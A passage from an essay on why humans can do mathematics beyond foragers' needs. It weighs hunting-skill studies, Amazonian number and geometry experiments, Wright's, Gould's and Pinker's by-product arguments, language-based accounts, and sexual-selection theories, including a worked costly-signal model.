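Once, they dug several holes and missed. One man then tore down a vine, knotted the end and pushed it down the burrow as far as it would go, twirling it so that the knot made a noise. The others listened and marked the spot. He broke off the vine at the entrance, pulled it out and laid it on the ground along the line of the burrow. They dug where they had heard the knot and reached the armadillo on the first try.

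The hunters used the vine to measure a length underground, where nobody could see it, and transfer it to the surface. They were reasoning about space to get food, and they did it without numbers. But this is one story, which Pinker chose because it is impressive, so it can't show how often hunters need to improvise like this.

### The age at which hunters are at their best

If hunting depends on knowledge that is hard to acquire, hunters should keep improving after their bodies stop growing. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000) built on this idea in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*, proposing that long childhoods, long lives and great intelligence evolved together when human ancestors turned to nutritious foods that are difficult to get. Children consume more than they produce for many years while they learn, and skilled adults make up the difference. According to figures from Kaplan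 that Pinker cites, men in foraging societies don't produce as much food as they eat until they are 18. Their output peaks at 32, stays level until about 45 and then declines gently.

Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez (2006), in *How long does it take to become a proficient hunter?*, tested whether the delay comes from learning or only from physical growth. They studied the Tsimane' of lowland Bolivia, who farm, fish and hunt. From October 2002 to July 2003 they interviewed 59 men every other day about their hunting, and recorded 420 trips and 654 kills. None of the men had been to school, so lessons had not taken time away from hunting. The researchers also measured the men's strength and separated the stages of a hunt to see at what age men were best at each.

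| What Gurven and colleagues measured | Age at which it was highest |
|---|---|
| Signs of animals found per hour (smells, sounds, tracks, droppings) | mid-20s |
| Body strength | 29 |
| Animals met per hour | 37 |
| Kill rate | 39 |
| Food energy gained per hour | about 45 |

Hunters took longest to learn how to find an animal and get into position for a good shot before it fled. Shooting did not hold younger men back. In archery contests with wristwatches as prizes, performance mostly followed body weight and levelled off early. Recognising tracks took longer to learn than shooting. When the researchers showed 42 men and boys cards with the prints of 16 animals, those aged 35 to 40 scored highest.

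The statistics are less clear-cut than the table. Gurven and colleagues used age as a proxy for experience, but young people also gain weight as they get older. When the researchers analyzed age and weight together, neither had a statistically reliable effect of its own on food energy gained per hour. More than half the hunts also involved shotguns or dogs, which the researchers suggest reduce the value of skill. They cite the Aché of Paraguay, who relied more on difficult traditional methods and had twice as wide a gap between hunters aged 20 and 40.

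Studies elsewhere also suggest that hunting takes decades to master. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (2017), a review, reports that Aché men were best at finding prey in their late thirties and best at hunting monkeys, which are hard to hunt, in their forties. Among the Gidra of New Guinea, men between 35 and 45 were four times as successful as teenagers and young adults, regardless of size and strength. Easier foods take less time to master. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (2022) combines many studies to estimate that children bring in about a fifth of a 20-year-old's returns by age five and half by age ten. *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* (2023) found that people on the island became good at collecting shellfish early and at hunting late.

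A much larger study has since weakened the case for a long apprenticeship. In *The life history of human foraging*, Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020) analysed about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites. They estimated that the average hunter's skill peaks at 33, but is already at 89 per cent of its maximum at 18 and does not fall below that level until after 56. Skill peaked at about 24 at two sites and at 45 at another. Gurven, a co-author of this study, had earlier found that Tsimane' men gained most food per hour at 45, but the new estimates put their peak skill between 32 and 36.

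Late mastery also shows only that there is a lot to learn, and some of that could be memory and practice. Differences between individuals may be better evidence about reasoning. Liebenberg reports a study of Ju/'hoansi hunters by the anthropologist Richard Lee, in which 17 per cent of the men aged 15 to 38 made 70 per cent of that group's kills of kudu, a large antelope, and almost half made none. Liebenberg attributes this to differences in intellect, since kudu live in woodland and require speculative tracking. But a count of kills, like a count of races won, can exaggerate differences in ability, and it also depends on luck and the time each man spent hunting.

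Successful hunters shared meat with unsuccessful ones, so their own families did not eat all the extra meat. Liebenberg sees sharing as an advantage because it left trackers free to try out ideas that might fail. Sharing also reduces the advantage that selection could act on, unless good hunters got something else in return.

Most of this evidence is about men, though both sexes have mathematical ability. This is not a serious objection, because men and women share nearly all their genes, so selection on one sex would change both. Gathering also takes skill. Gurven and colleagues cite large effects of experience on cracking mongongo nuts in Botswana and digging tubers in Tanzania.

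### Counting without number words

Hunting shows that foragers reason well about animals and places. Psychologists have gone to the Amazon to find out what people understand about numbers without schooling, and sometimes without words for them.

The Pirahã are a small group in the Brazilian Amazon who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon reported tests with Pirahã adults, whose language he took to have words only for one, two and many. In one test he laid out a row of batteries and asked for a row with the same number. In another he showed people a group of nuts, put them in a can and took them out one by one, asking each time whether any were left. People did well up to two or three. Beyond that, their errors grew in proportion to the number, as happens when anyone estimates a quantity at a glance.

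Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues repeated the tests in 2008. They found that the Pirahã have no word even for exactly one, and that the word thought to mean "one" can refer to any small amount. People matched rows of up to ten objects almost perfectly when everything stayed in view, but made errors when they had to remember the quantity. In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora again found errors above three, even in simple matching. They thought the 2008 results might have been better because people in that village had earlier been taught invented number words.

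The Pirahã case also bears on Huxley's yams. Daniel Everett, who lived among the Pirahã for years, wrote that in 1980 they asked him to teach them to count because they suspected that river traders were cheating them. After eight months of evening classes, nobody could count to ten. The adults' failure is poor evidence about what a Pirahã child could learn. But the Pirahã had been trading without exact numbers, and having a reason to count had not by itself led them to develop counting.

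The Mundurukú, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, have number words only up to about five, and use the larger ones loosely. In 2004 Pierre Pica, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed them clouds of up to 80 dots and asked which had more, or asked them to add two clouds together and compare the total with a third. The Mundurukú made these estimates nearly as well as French adults. The researchers also tested exact subtraction by showing a few dots going into a can and some coming out, then asking how many remained. The answer was never more than two, but people went wrong once the starting number passed four or so.

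Comparisons between whole peoples don't show whether number words matter or something else about the culture does. In a 2022 study, Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi tested 30 Tsimane' adults, whose language has a full set of number words but who differ in how many they know. Each person matched sets of objects exactly up to some number and estimated beyond it, and that number was never higher than the highest the person could count to.

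So understanding exact numbers above about four appears to depend on learning a list of counting words. People invent and teach these lists, and some foraging peoples have had long ones. The sense of rough quantity needs no words, but monkeys, pigeons and fish have it too, so it can't explain why humans alone do mathematics. If ancestral foragers had no counting words, selection could not have favoured skill at exact arithmetic, and they passed on the ability to learn to count instead.

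### Geometry without lessons

People without schooling do better at geometry. In 2006 Dehaene, Véronique Izard, Pica and Elizabeth Spelke showed Mundurukú adults and children sets of six pictures, five of which shared a property that the sixth lacked, and asked them to pick out the sixth. The property might be parallel lines, a right angle, a midpoint or a closed figure. The Mundurukú got about two-thirds right, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. American children did about as well, and American adults did better. The Mundurukú had most trouble with mirror images and other transformations. In a second test they used a simple map, an unfamiliar kind of drawing to them, to find an object hidden in one of three containers, and succeeded about seven times in ten.

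Recognising a right angle is still perception, but in 2011 Izard and colleagues asked the Mundurukú about things nobody can see, such as straight lines that go on for ever. The Mundurukú answered that through a point beside a line there is exactly one other line that never meets it, which is a modern form of Euclid's parallel postulate. When the researchers showed them two corners of a triangle on a flat surface and asked for the third, they estimated angles that added up to about 180 degrees.

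Other animals may not see shapes this way. In 2021 Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues asked people to pick the odd one out of six four-sided figures. French adults, French kindergarten children and Himba adults from Namibia with little or no schooling all found the task easier with regular figures, such as squares, than with irregular ones. Baboons showed no such difference even after long training.

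These results fit the reply well. People who travel widely and return home by a different route have a use for directions and distances, and the Mundurukú have intuitions about both without lessons. But the tests can't show that the intuitions came from hunting or travelling. Rats and ants also find their way home, and as far as anyone knows they have no intuitions about parallel lines.

### Where the reply runs out

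Wallace was wrong that a forager could manage with little more than an ape's mind. Trackers predict events they have never seen, and drop a hypothesis when signs on the ground contradict it. This leaves fewer abilities to explain beyond those foragers needed, mostly exact calculation, algebra and proof.

Proof is the hardest of these to find in a hunter's work. Suppose someone playing with pebbles notices that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and guesses that adding the odd numbers in order always makes a square. So far the person is reasoning as a tracker does, by seeing a pattern and predicting the next case. Each successful prediction makes the guess more credible, but no number of them can prove it for every case.

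A proof can show that adding the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, always gives a square. If a square has *n* pebbles on each side, adding *n* pebbles along one side, *n* along an adjacent side and one in the corner makes the next larger square. That takes 2*n* + 1 pebbles, which is always the next odd number. Since a single pebble is already a square, every further odd number turns one square into the next.

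The argument uses a letter to stand for any number, and its conclusion covers infinitely many cases. A hunter wants to know where one particular kudu went, and a rule that usually holds for kudu is good enough to feed him. The ethnography describes no situation in which a forager would benefit from being right about all possible cases.

Yet the steps are ordinary. Anyone who can picture where an antelope will go can picture a row of pebbles along the side of a square, and the logic is no harder than that of the missing mouse. Foragers lacked practice in applying such reasoning to objects that exist only in the mind. Pinker holds that people can do this by treating abstract things as if they were concrete. On that view, the reasoning evolved for hunting and gathering, and mathematics is a by-product.

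## The reply that mathematics is a by-product

The American philosopher Chauncey Wright, who earned his living calculating astronomical tables for a nautical almanac, offered this explanation the same year Wallace's essay appeared. In *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870), a review of Wallace's book, he accepted that foragers could learn to do far more than they did, but denied that they therefore had more brain than they needed. He suggested that what a person can do beyond his needs might be "only incidental to the powers which are directly serviceable".

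Wright drew a comparison with suction, which many animals use to feed or to cling to things and which pumps also use. Nobody concludes from this that a leech has a faculty it doesn't need, or that some intelligence gave it suction in preparation for the pump. Selection can put a physical principle to one use, but it did not create the principle and cannot confine it to that use. Wright also used one of Wallace's own observations against him. Wallace had reported that, in captivity, some birds with little song of their own learn much better songs from other species, but he had never suggested that anyone guided the evolution of their voices.

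The comparison shows that a useful power can have untried uses, but not that mathematics is an untried use of any power foragers had. To make that case, Wright turned to language, which he thought Wallace had unaccountably overlooked. A dog that hears its master say "walk" thinks of going out. To say the word, a speaker has to go from the idea back to the sign that usually suggests it, and choose that sign on purpose. Wright compared this reversal to repeating a sentence backwards. He suspected that even slight skill with language takes more brain power than the greatest skill at anything else, and he saw abstract reasoning as "but another step in the same direction".

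On this view, the ideas of number and infinity are implicit in even the simplest vocabulary. The word "kudu" applies to every kudu, including those nobody has seen, much as a letter in algebra can stand for any number. Wright attributed most of the difference between a forager and a philosopher to practice and to the "external inheritances of civilization", which would include books and schools.

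Wright admitted that nobody knew how much brain power language requires, so this part of his case was a guess. The step from words to mathematics is also longer than he suggested, because people can use words without proving anything.

### Darwin, James and Weismann

Near the end of *The Descent of Man*, Darwin attributed the large human brain chiefly to the early use of some simple form of language, and credited Wright with the idea. He wrote that language sets off trains of thought that the senses alone would never start. He added that abstraction and reasoning would have followed from the improvement of other mental faculties, but that they also depended on considerable culture. This comes close to calling them by-products, though Darwin did not repeat Wright's point about incidental powers in that passage.

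The psychologist William James, who belonged to the same discussion club as Wright in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed that point in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He argued that a nervous system as complex as ours must have many reactions that are side effects of useful ones. Seasickness is his clearest example, because it benefits nobody and depends on organs of balance that people need. He counted the love of music as another side effect, and thought that much of our higher intellectual life had also entered the mind "by the back stairs". He thought mathematics grows out of comparing things and putting them in order. Anyone who can see that one stick is longer than a second, and the second longer than a third, can see that the first is longer than the third without laying them side by side.

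In an 1889 essay, Weismann applied the idea to music, treating the musical sense as a by-product of the hearing that animals need to survive. His support is significant because he believed in the power of selection as firmly as anyone. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) names Wallace and Weismann as the two men who popularised the belief that selection is nearly omnipotent. Wallace concluded from that belief that a useless talent must have some other cause, while Weismann saw that selection could produce one indirectly.

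### Spandrels and the factory computer

Gould and Lewontin took their example of spandrels from St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on four round arches, which leave four tapering triangular spaces beneath it. The mosaic artists put an evangelist in each space, with a man below him pouring water from a jar to represent a biblical river. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of regularly making this mistake by dividing an animal into separate traits and inventing a use for each. One of their examples was a museum label on the puzzle of what *Tyrannosaurus* did with its tiny front legs. The legs may simply have shrunk as the head and hind legs grew.

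A by-product can still have large consequences. Gould pointed out in *The Pattern of Life's History* that a round dome has no structural need for decoration in four parts, yet all but one of the domes at St Mark's have it, to match the spandrels below. He thought that most of what the human brain does is probably made up of spandrels. Critics objected that the spaces in Venice are not spandrels in the architectural sense and that they serve a purpose. Gould replied in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (1997) that he and Lewontin had meant only the number and shape of the spaces, which follow from the decision to use four arches.

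Gould and Vrba (1982) illustrated their new term "exaptation" with one of Darwin's examples. The bones of a newborn mammal's skull have not yet fused, which helps the head through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles also have unfused skulls, and they only have to break out of an egg. The gaps between the bones therefore did not evolve to make birth easier, although mammals could hardly do without them.

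Gould and Vrba close the paper by arguing, in response to Wallace, that a brain selected for certain functions can, because its structure is so intricate, also work in countless ways unrelated to them. They credit Darwin with seeing this flaw in Wallace's argument. This is generous, because Darwin made the point clearly about the hand but only loosely about the mind, and Wright had already expressed it better.

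Some biologists reject the distinction between a feature's original use and its later ones. *Just not so stories*, a 2002 commentary, argues that a feature's history makes no difference to selection, so any effect of the feature that helps an animal survive and reproduce is one of its functions. This objection is reasonable for feathers, since flight helps birds survive, but it does not affect Wallace's problem, because mathematics had no effect on the survival of foragers.

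Gould's best-known illustration, reprinted in the blog post *Order of the Universe #39* (2012), is that a computer installed to keep a factory's accounts could also perform many more complex tasks unrelated to that job. A mechanical adding machine can keep accounts too, but it can do nothing else. The computer is versatile because its makers had many customers with different needs and designed it to run any program. Gould's comparison therefore assumes that the brain resembles the computer more than the adding machine. An answer to Wallace must explain why selection for a limited set of tasks would produce a general device.

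### Why a general rule can be cheaper

Suppose, for example, that an animal benefits from adding any two numbers from 1 to 100 but gains nothing from adding larger ones. It could store every answer in a table, which would need 10,000 entries because there are 100 choices for each number. Or it could use the method children learn at school, which needs only the sums of single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a rule for carrying.

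| Largest number to add | Entries in a complete table | Single-digit sums the carrying rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The rule also works on numbers that our ancestors never encountered. To add 4,768 and 3,589, we start on the right with 8 + 9, which is 17, so we write 7 and carry 1. Next, 6 + 8 + 1 is 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. Then 7 + 5 + 1 is 13, so we write 3 and carry 1, and finally 4 + 3 + 1 is 8. The answer is 8,357. The rule has no limit at 100, so someone who wanted it to stop there would have to add an instruction.

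If stored entries take up brain tissue, and tissue uses energy, then selection for sums up to 100 favours the rule over the table. An animal that uses the rule can do far more sums than it needs, yet uses less energy than one that stores only the sums it needs. Selection would therefore produce an ability beyond the species' needs, which Wallace assumed would not happen.

A list of answers is sometimes more economical than a general method. For sums up to 3 + 3 the table is much smaller, so a species with few and simple problems does better with a list of responses. A rough estimate may also be good enough, and it takes fewer resources than either. The sense of quantity that people share with monkeys and fish gives estimates of this kind. The argument works only if foragers faced too many different problems for a list to cover, and the evidence from tracking suggests that they did.

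Selection also has to reach the rule by small steps, each of them useful. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because an animal that added the columns but never carried would still get many sums right. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 55 add up to 9 or less and need no carrying.

A person can also know a general rule without being able to apply it in every case. Few people can add two ten-digit numbers without pencil and paper. The rule they know covers the sum, but they lose track of the digits. Writing removes this limit on memory, which suggests one reason why an ability could go unused for so long and then appear without any change in the brain.

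Carrying is a recent invention that depends on written numerals, so no forager's brain contained it. The example shows only that a compact rule can be the efficient solution. Grammar is a better candidate for compact rules that foragers had. Pinker estimates that a speaker has on average about ten choices of word at each point in a sentence, which gives about 10<sup>20</sup> possible sentences of twenty words. Hearing them all at one a second would take about three trillion years. Nobody can have learned them as a list, and speakers of every known language understand sentences they have never heard.

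### Pinker against Gould

In June 1997 Gould published a two-part attack on what he called Darwinian fundamentalism. His targets included evolutionary psychology, which tries to explain mental faculties by the problems human ancestors had to solve. He wrote that selection had made the human brain big, but that most of its abilities might be spandrels, or by-products, of its complex structure. The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Pinker in reply, with Gould's answer, on 9 October.

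Pinker's sharpest objection was that the by-product argument is circular. Gould had written that by-products "may later be co-opted" for useful purposes, and Pinker asked what does the co-opting. Most snails have a space around the axis of their shell, and a few species brood their eggs in it. Those species are no more intelligent than other snails, so natural selection must have altered their bodies and behaviour to make use of the space. People can also find uses for by-products within a lifetime, as when they rest spectacles on their noses. But that takes intelligence, and a theory of the brain has to explain how human intelligence originated.

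Gould answered that he had always accepted that selection may later modify a spandrel. He was concerned with how the feature began, and the space in a snail's shell begins as a geometric consequence of winding a tube around an axis. His human example was the knowledge that we will die. He argued that nobody could suppose consciousness evolved to teach us this, yet the knowledge follows from consciousness and may have inspired religion.

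This does not answer the charge about people. Pinker is right that by-products cannot explain why humans are clever enough to exploit by-products. But the charge does not apply to the narrower claim that foragers became intelligent because intelligence was useful, and that mathematics followed as a by-product. Gould's reply allows for this claim, since he says consciousness almost certainly evolved as an adaptation. His position on mathematics is therefore not circular, but he had to take the explanation of why people became intelligent from somebody else.

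Pinker also accused Gould of confusing a big brain with a complex one. He argued that size alone is a burden, because a large brain consumes nutrients and makes childbirth dangerous. Large size must therefore be a by-product of selection for better reasoning, which needs more tissue. Gould did not respond to this point, and Pinker's argument is much stronger, given that an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's.

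Gould could have partly defended his view by arguing that selection for brain size would also change how the brain is organised. Balari and Lorenzo (2010) observe in *Specters of Marx* that the parts of a brain do not all grow at the same rate, so a larger brain cannot keep the same wiring. To go on working efficiently, it has to divide into tightly connected compartments, and they conclude that "bigger automatically means rewired". But there is no reason why reorganisation forced by growth should produce good reasoning rather than something useless or harmful.

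A third disagreement was about design. Pinker argued that only natural selection can build complex design, that the brain shows complex design, and that selection must therefore explain much of the brain. Gould objected that a structure can be complex without being a good design for anything. He is right, and mathematics is one ability to which Pinker's argument doesn't apply. People do mathematics slowly, make frequent mistakes and need years of instruction, which is evidence against an organ built for the purpose.

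Pinker's letter likewise lists science, along with art, music and religion, among the activities that most evolutionary psychologists regard as spandrels. Despite the insults, the two men gave much the same answer to Wallace's question about abstract thought, but they differed over how much of the rest of the mind to explain in the same way.

### Reasoning by metaphor

In 2010 Pinker proposed a mechanism that neither man had supplied in 1997. He started with ordinary sentences that use one verb for both physical and abstract events. A messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance goes to Fred, a traffic light goes from green to red and a meeting goes from three o'clock to four, but only the messenger travels. Similarly, Rose can force a door to open, force Sadie to leave or force herself to leave, but only forcing the door requires a push.

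Pinker holds that when people use words for space and force to talk about possession and social relations, they carry over the logic along with the words. If a messenger has gone from Paris to Istanbul, he is in Istanbul now and was not there before. Likewise, if Michael has given Lisa a book, she owns it now and did not own it before. Force supports inferences about what would have happened otherwise. If Rose had not pushed the door, it would have stayed shut, and if Michael had not forced Lisa to be polite to Sam, she would not have been polite.

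An object's position therefore works like the value of a variable, and a push like a cause. Pinker regards variables and causes as the basic elements of scientific thinking. A mind has what it needs for science if it can reason about places and pushes, notice when something else has the same structure, and combine the results as grammar combines phrases. He calls this ability metaphorical abstraction. He thinks children use it to get beyond a rough sense of number, when they notice that a growing quantity, a movement along a line and the next word in the counting list correspond to one another.

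He also narrows the problem by pointing out how badly people do without teaching. Their untaught physics resembles the medieval theory that a thrown stone carries an internal force that gradually runs out. On his account, evolution gave people the ability to learn mathematics through hard work, so there is no ready-made mathematical faculty to explain.

One objection is that these metaphors may be dead. English speakers may say that a meeting "goes" from three to four because they learned the phrase, without thinking of movement. Pinker replies with mistakes that children cannot have copied from their parents, such as "My dolly is scrunched from someone", where the child treats the person who did the damage as the place it came from. He also cites experiments in which simple spatial reasoning interfered with people's thinking about time and possession.

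This evidence makes it likely that the metaphors are alive. It gives weaker support to the claim that people borrow spatial reasoning for abstract thought, since reasoning about space and reasoning about time might both draw on a single, more abstract system. The best reason to think that spatial reasoning came first is that other animals have it too.

Metaphors also mislead. A messenger who leaves Paris is no longer there, but a teacher who passes on an idea still has it. Pinker uses this difference to explain why people lose little by sharing knowledge. A person must therefore already know which inferences to drop to use the metaphor safely.

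Mathematicians often have to reject what a physical metaphor implies. Taking stones from a pile leaves fewer stones. But taking the odd numbers from the whole numbers leaves just as many numbers, because each whole number pairs with its double: 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on without end. Mathematicians accepted this result even though it contradicts people's experience with piles, so they cannot be reasoning by metaphor alone.

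Another difficulty is that Pinker does not regard metaphorical abstraction itself as a by-product. He says it evolved to multiply the opportunities for inference outside its original domains. He therefore has to show that foragers gained from it, just as he required Gould to explain the intelligence that exploits spandrels. The armadillo hunt, his main example of forager ingenuity, does not show this, because the hunters reasoned directly about smoke, sound and distance.

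### Starting from language

Other writers have followed Wright and begun with language. In Bickerton's account, scavengers had to tell one another about carcasses that the listeners could not see. Linguists call this displaced reference. Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace (2017) endorse the account in *A review of Robert C. Berwick and Noam Chomsky's Why Only Us*, arguing that words for absent things gave humans ideas that did not depend on their immediate situation. Such ideas would be a natural starting point for mathematics, because numbers cannot be seen or touched.

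The main objection is that other animals refer to absent things too. Honeybees dance to direct other bees to flowers some distance from the hive, yet they have no language. Balari and Lorenzo raise this in their hostile review of Bickerton's earlier book, *Adam's Tongue* (2009). Bickerton cannot easily reply that human ancestors already had larger brains, because in that book he denied that language needed a big brain and held that brains grew because of language. That leaves him without a good explanation of why scavenging should have led to language in one species when foraging did not in another.

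Berwick and Chomsky answer Wallace with a theory of grammar in which all sentence structure comes from one operation, which they call Merge. Merge joins two items into a unit, which it can then combine with something else. "The" and "dog" make "the dog", which joins with "chased" to make "chased the dog", and so on without limit. Berwick and Chomsky propose that a minor mutation produced Merge in one or two people between about 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. Its carriers could benefit without speaking, because Merge improved their planning and inference.

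In *On Phases* (2008), Chomsky had already suggested how arithmetic could follow. He imagined a language with a single word, "one". Applying Merge to it gives a new unit that can stand for two, applying Merge again gives three, and so on without end. Addition can then be defined in the same terms. On this account, counting is grammar applied to a single word, and a mutation that helped people plan would also have given them the whole numbers.

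Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace object that Merge needs something to combine, and the theory does not explain where words came from. Berwick and Chomsky assume mental units that resemble words but are not spoken, and they admit that the origin of these units is a mystery. The theory also does little to explain what circumstances would have made a new mental operation useful.

The evidence about number is a separate problem for Chomsky's account. The Pirahã speak a full human language but do not count. Chomsky can reply that they have the capacity and do not use it, which is probably true, but then something besides grammar has to bring the capacity out. There is also evidence that adults can do arithmetic without intact grammar. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men whose brain damage had severely impaired their grammar. The men could not reliably tell who did what in a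 sentence such as "The man killed the lion", but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, and they solved problems with brackets. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned professional mathematicians while they judged mathematical statements, and found activity mostly outside the areas that handle language.

These studies count against the idea that adults do mathematics with the machinery of grammar. They do not show that someone without language could learn mathematics, since all the subjects had learned it through words.

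### What a by-product claim has to show

Calling an ability a by-product is as easy as inventing a use for it, and Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998) argue in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* that both kinds of claim need evidence. Someone who says that a feature is a by-product should name the adaptation it comes from and explain why the two go together. The navel, for example, is a by-product of the umbilical cord, which leaves a scar when it falls off. If the feature has since acquired a new use, the person making the claim should also say whether natural selection or human ingenuity gave it that use. Buss and colleagues criticise Gould for listing religion, writing, art, commerce and war as spandrels without meeting these requirements.

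Buss and colleagues use "exaptation" more strictly, only for features whose new use raises fitness. By that definition, mathematics would be a by-product rather than an exaptation, something people use for their own reasons, as they use their hands to play tennis.

A by-product explanation can be tested if it specifies an adaptation and how the by-product is linked to it, as one proposal about spotted hyenas did. Female spotted hyenas have genitals that look almost exactly like a male's, and they display them when members of a clan meet. One zoologist inferred that the organs had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba proposed that they are a by-product of high levels of male hormones, which selection favoured because they made females large and dominant. If so, females of related species with ordinary genitals should have lower levels, and measurements published in 1979 showed this in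 the other two species examined. But when Christine Drea and colleagues later gave pregnant spotted hyenas drugs that block male hormones, their daughters were still born with male-looking genitals, so hormones cannot be the whole explanation.

The by-product account of mathematics explains well who found the new use for existing mental abilities. Reading is a close parallel. Boyd (2010), in *Primed for Reading*, a review of a book by Dehaene, points out that writing is only a few thousand years old, so the brain's machinery for reading cannot have evolved for that purpose. Scribes, priests and printers gradually worked out writing systems that the human brain could use. People similarly adjusted numerals and the carrying rule to suit the brain.

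There is also good evidence that mathematics is not an adaptation in its own right. Buss and colleagues expect an adaptation to develop reliably and work efficiently and precisely. Children everywhere learn to talk without lessons, but some peoples have lived without exact arithmetic, and even schooled adults make mistakes with fractions.

It is much less clear which adaptation mathematics comes from. Tracking, grammar and spatial metaphor are all candidates, and each leads to different predictions. For example, if mathematics uses the same mental processes as spatial reasoning, spatial practice should improve mathematical ability. In 2022 Zachary Hawes and colleagues combined the results of 29 studies and found that spatial training raised mathematics scores modestly. This fits the idea that the two share some mental processes, but it does not rule out the other candidates.

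## The reply that mates favoured intellect

The replies so far depend on reasoning having been useful in a forager's work or talk. Darwin also recognised that a feature can spread without aiding survival if it helps an animal win mates, because an animal that dies young can still leave more offspring than one that reaches old age. He called this sexual selection. It can work through fights between rivals, which gave stags their antlers, or through the choices of mates, which gave peacocks their tails.

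If half of the short-tailed males in a population survive to breed and each survivor fathers four chicks, short-tailed males average two chicks each. If four in ten long-tailed males survive and each survivor fathers six, they average 2.4. Long tails will then spread even though fewer long-tailed males survive to breed.

Wallace's premise about need fails for traits that attract mates. Once an animal is warm enough, more fur only adds weight. But females compare each male with his rivals, so the male with the longest tail has the advantage however long the other tails are. Selection stops lengthening tails only when the extra deaths cancel out the extra matings. If people chose mates for their minds, the same process could have taken the mind past any practical need.

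### Wallace on singing

Wallace accepted sexual selection in animals in his 1870 essay, which begins by attributing almost all animal colour to "the combined influence of sexual selection and the need of protection". He considered the same explanation for the human voice and rejected it. The larynx, especially a woman's, has a power and sweetness that he thought foragers never used. He wrote that the men "certainly never choose their wives for fine voices", only for health, strength and beauty. He called the foragers' singing monotonous howling and claimed that the women hardly sang at all. The larynx therefore seemed to him, like the brain, to have been prepared for civilised people.

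Wallace had his facts wrong. Ju/'hoansi women, for example, sing in several interlocking parts while the men dance, often all night. He also left out women's choice of husbands. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argued that remote human ancestors sang to court one another, much as birds do, before they could speak.

Wallace later became a leading critic of sexual selection by mate choice in animals too. The American psychologist Geoffrey Miller writes in *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, a summary of his 2000 book, that Wallace came to see most male ornament as a side effect of males' greater energy. Wallace refused to accept this kind of by-product explanation for mathematical talent.

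### Miller's case

Miller applied Darwin's idea to the whole mind. He argues that the human brain looks more like an ornament than a tool. Different lineages often evolve the same efficient solution to a practical problem, whereas ornaments tend to use a lot of energy and be confined to one species. The human brain uses a lot of energy, no other living primate has one like it, and people show it off when they court. He compares art to the bowers that male bowerbirds build and decorate with flowers and shells, and that females inspect before choosing a mate. On his account, wit, storytelling and talk about ideas are similar displays.

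Courtship gives partners time to learn about each other's minds through conversation. Miller assumes that a couple talks for two hours a day at three words a second, and that the woman conceives after about three months. By then they would have spoken nearly two million words, about a million each, so someone with little to say would find it hard to hide that.

He also points out that English speakers know about 60,000 words, while Basic English, a simplified version from the 1920s, has only 850. People have written science textbooks in it. He infers that most words serve to impress. This is one of his weaker arguments, because the textbooks needed extra lists of scientific terms, and a forager who wants to warn someone about one poisonous plant among hundreds needs a name for it.

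The theory does better with hunting, since success in courtship could have rewarded good hunters even though they shared their meat. Miller cites the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argued that men hunt large animals mainly to attract women, and he reports that good hunters have more affairs than poor ones.

Miller also answers Wallace's 1889 argument that talent varies too much to have been produced by selection. A display that everybody performs equally well does not help anyone choose a mate, so Miller expects ornaments to exaggerate the differences between people.

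### Fisher's runaway process

The English geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed in 1930 that a mating preference and the trait it favours can reinforce each other. Suppose that some females happen to prefer slightly longer tails, and that offspring inherit both tail length and the preference. Females with the preference mate with long-tailed males, so their young tend to carry the genes for both. Whenever long-tailed males do well, the genes for the preference spread too. As the preference becomes more common, long-tailed males gain a greater mating advantage, so the trait and the preference increase together. The tail need not indicate anything good about the male. Mathematical models in the early 1980s showed that the process can work.

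Miller applied runaway selection to the brain in his 1993 doctoral thesis. If females came to prefer clever males, their children would inherit both the cleverness and the preference for it. This might explain why the brain tripled in size in about two million years, and why the increase happened in only one lineage, since a runaway depends on which preference happens to arise. He later rejected this version because it predicts that men would be far more intelligent than women, just as peacocks have far longer tails than peahens.

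### Costly signals

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that ornaments carry information because they are a burden to the animals that bear them. A starving peacock cannot spare the energy to grow a large tail, so a large tail is evidence of a healthy male.

In a simple model of this process, let *q* be an individual's quality, such as its health and freedom from harmful mutations, and let *s* be the size of its display. The display raises fitness by *bs* through mating, where *b* is the benefit per unit of display, and lowers it by *s*²/(2*q*). This loss grows faster than the display does and is smaller for individuals of higher quality. The net gain is *bs* − *s*²/(2*q*).

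Increasing the display slightly adds benefit at the rate *b* and cost at the rate *s*/*q*. The increase is worthwhile as long as *s*/*q* is less than *b*, so the best display is *s* = *bq*, which is proportional to quality. If *b* is 2, the figures are as follows.

| Quality | Best display | Benefit | Cost | Net gain | Net gain if an individual of quality 1 copies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
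| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

An individual of quality 1 could produce the display of an individual of quality 3, but it would lose 6 instead of gaining 2. A chooser who sees a display of 6 can therefore halve it and correctly infer a quality of 3.

The signal works because the same display is a greater burden to a poor individual than to a good one. If the burden were *s*²/2 for everyone, everyone would do best with a display of size *b*, and choosers would learn nothing from it.

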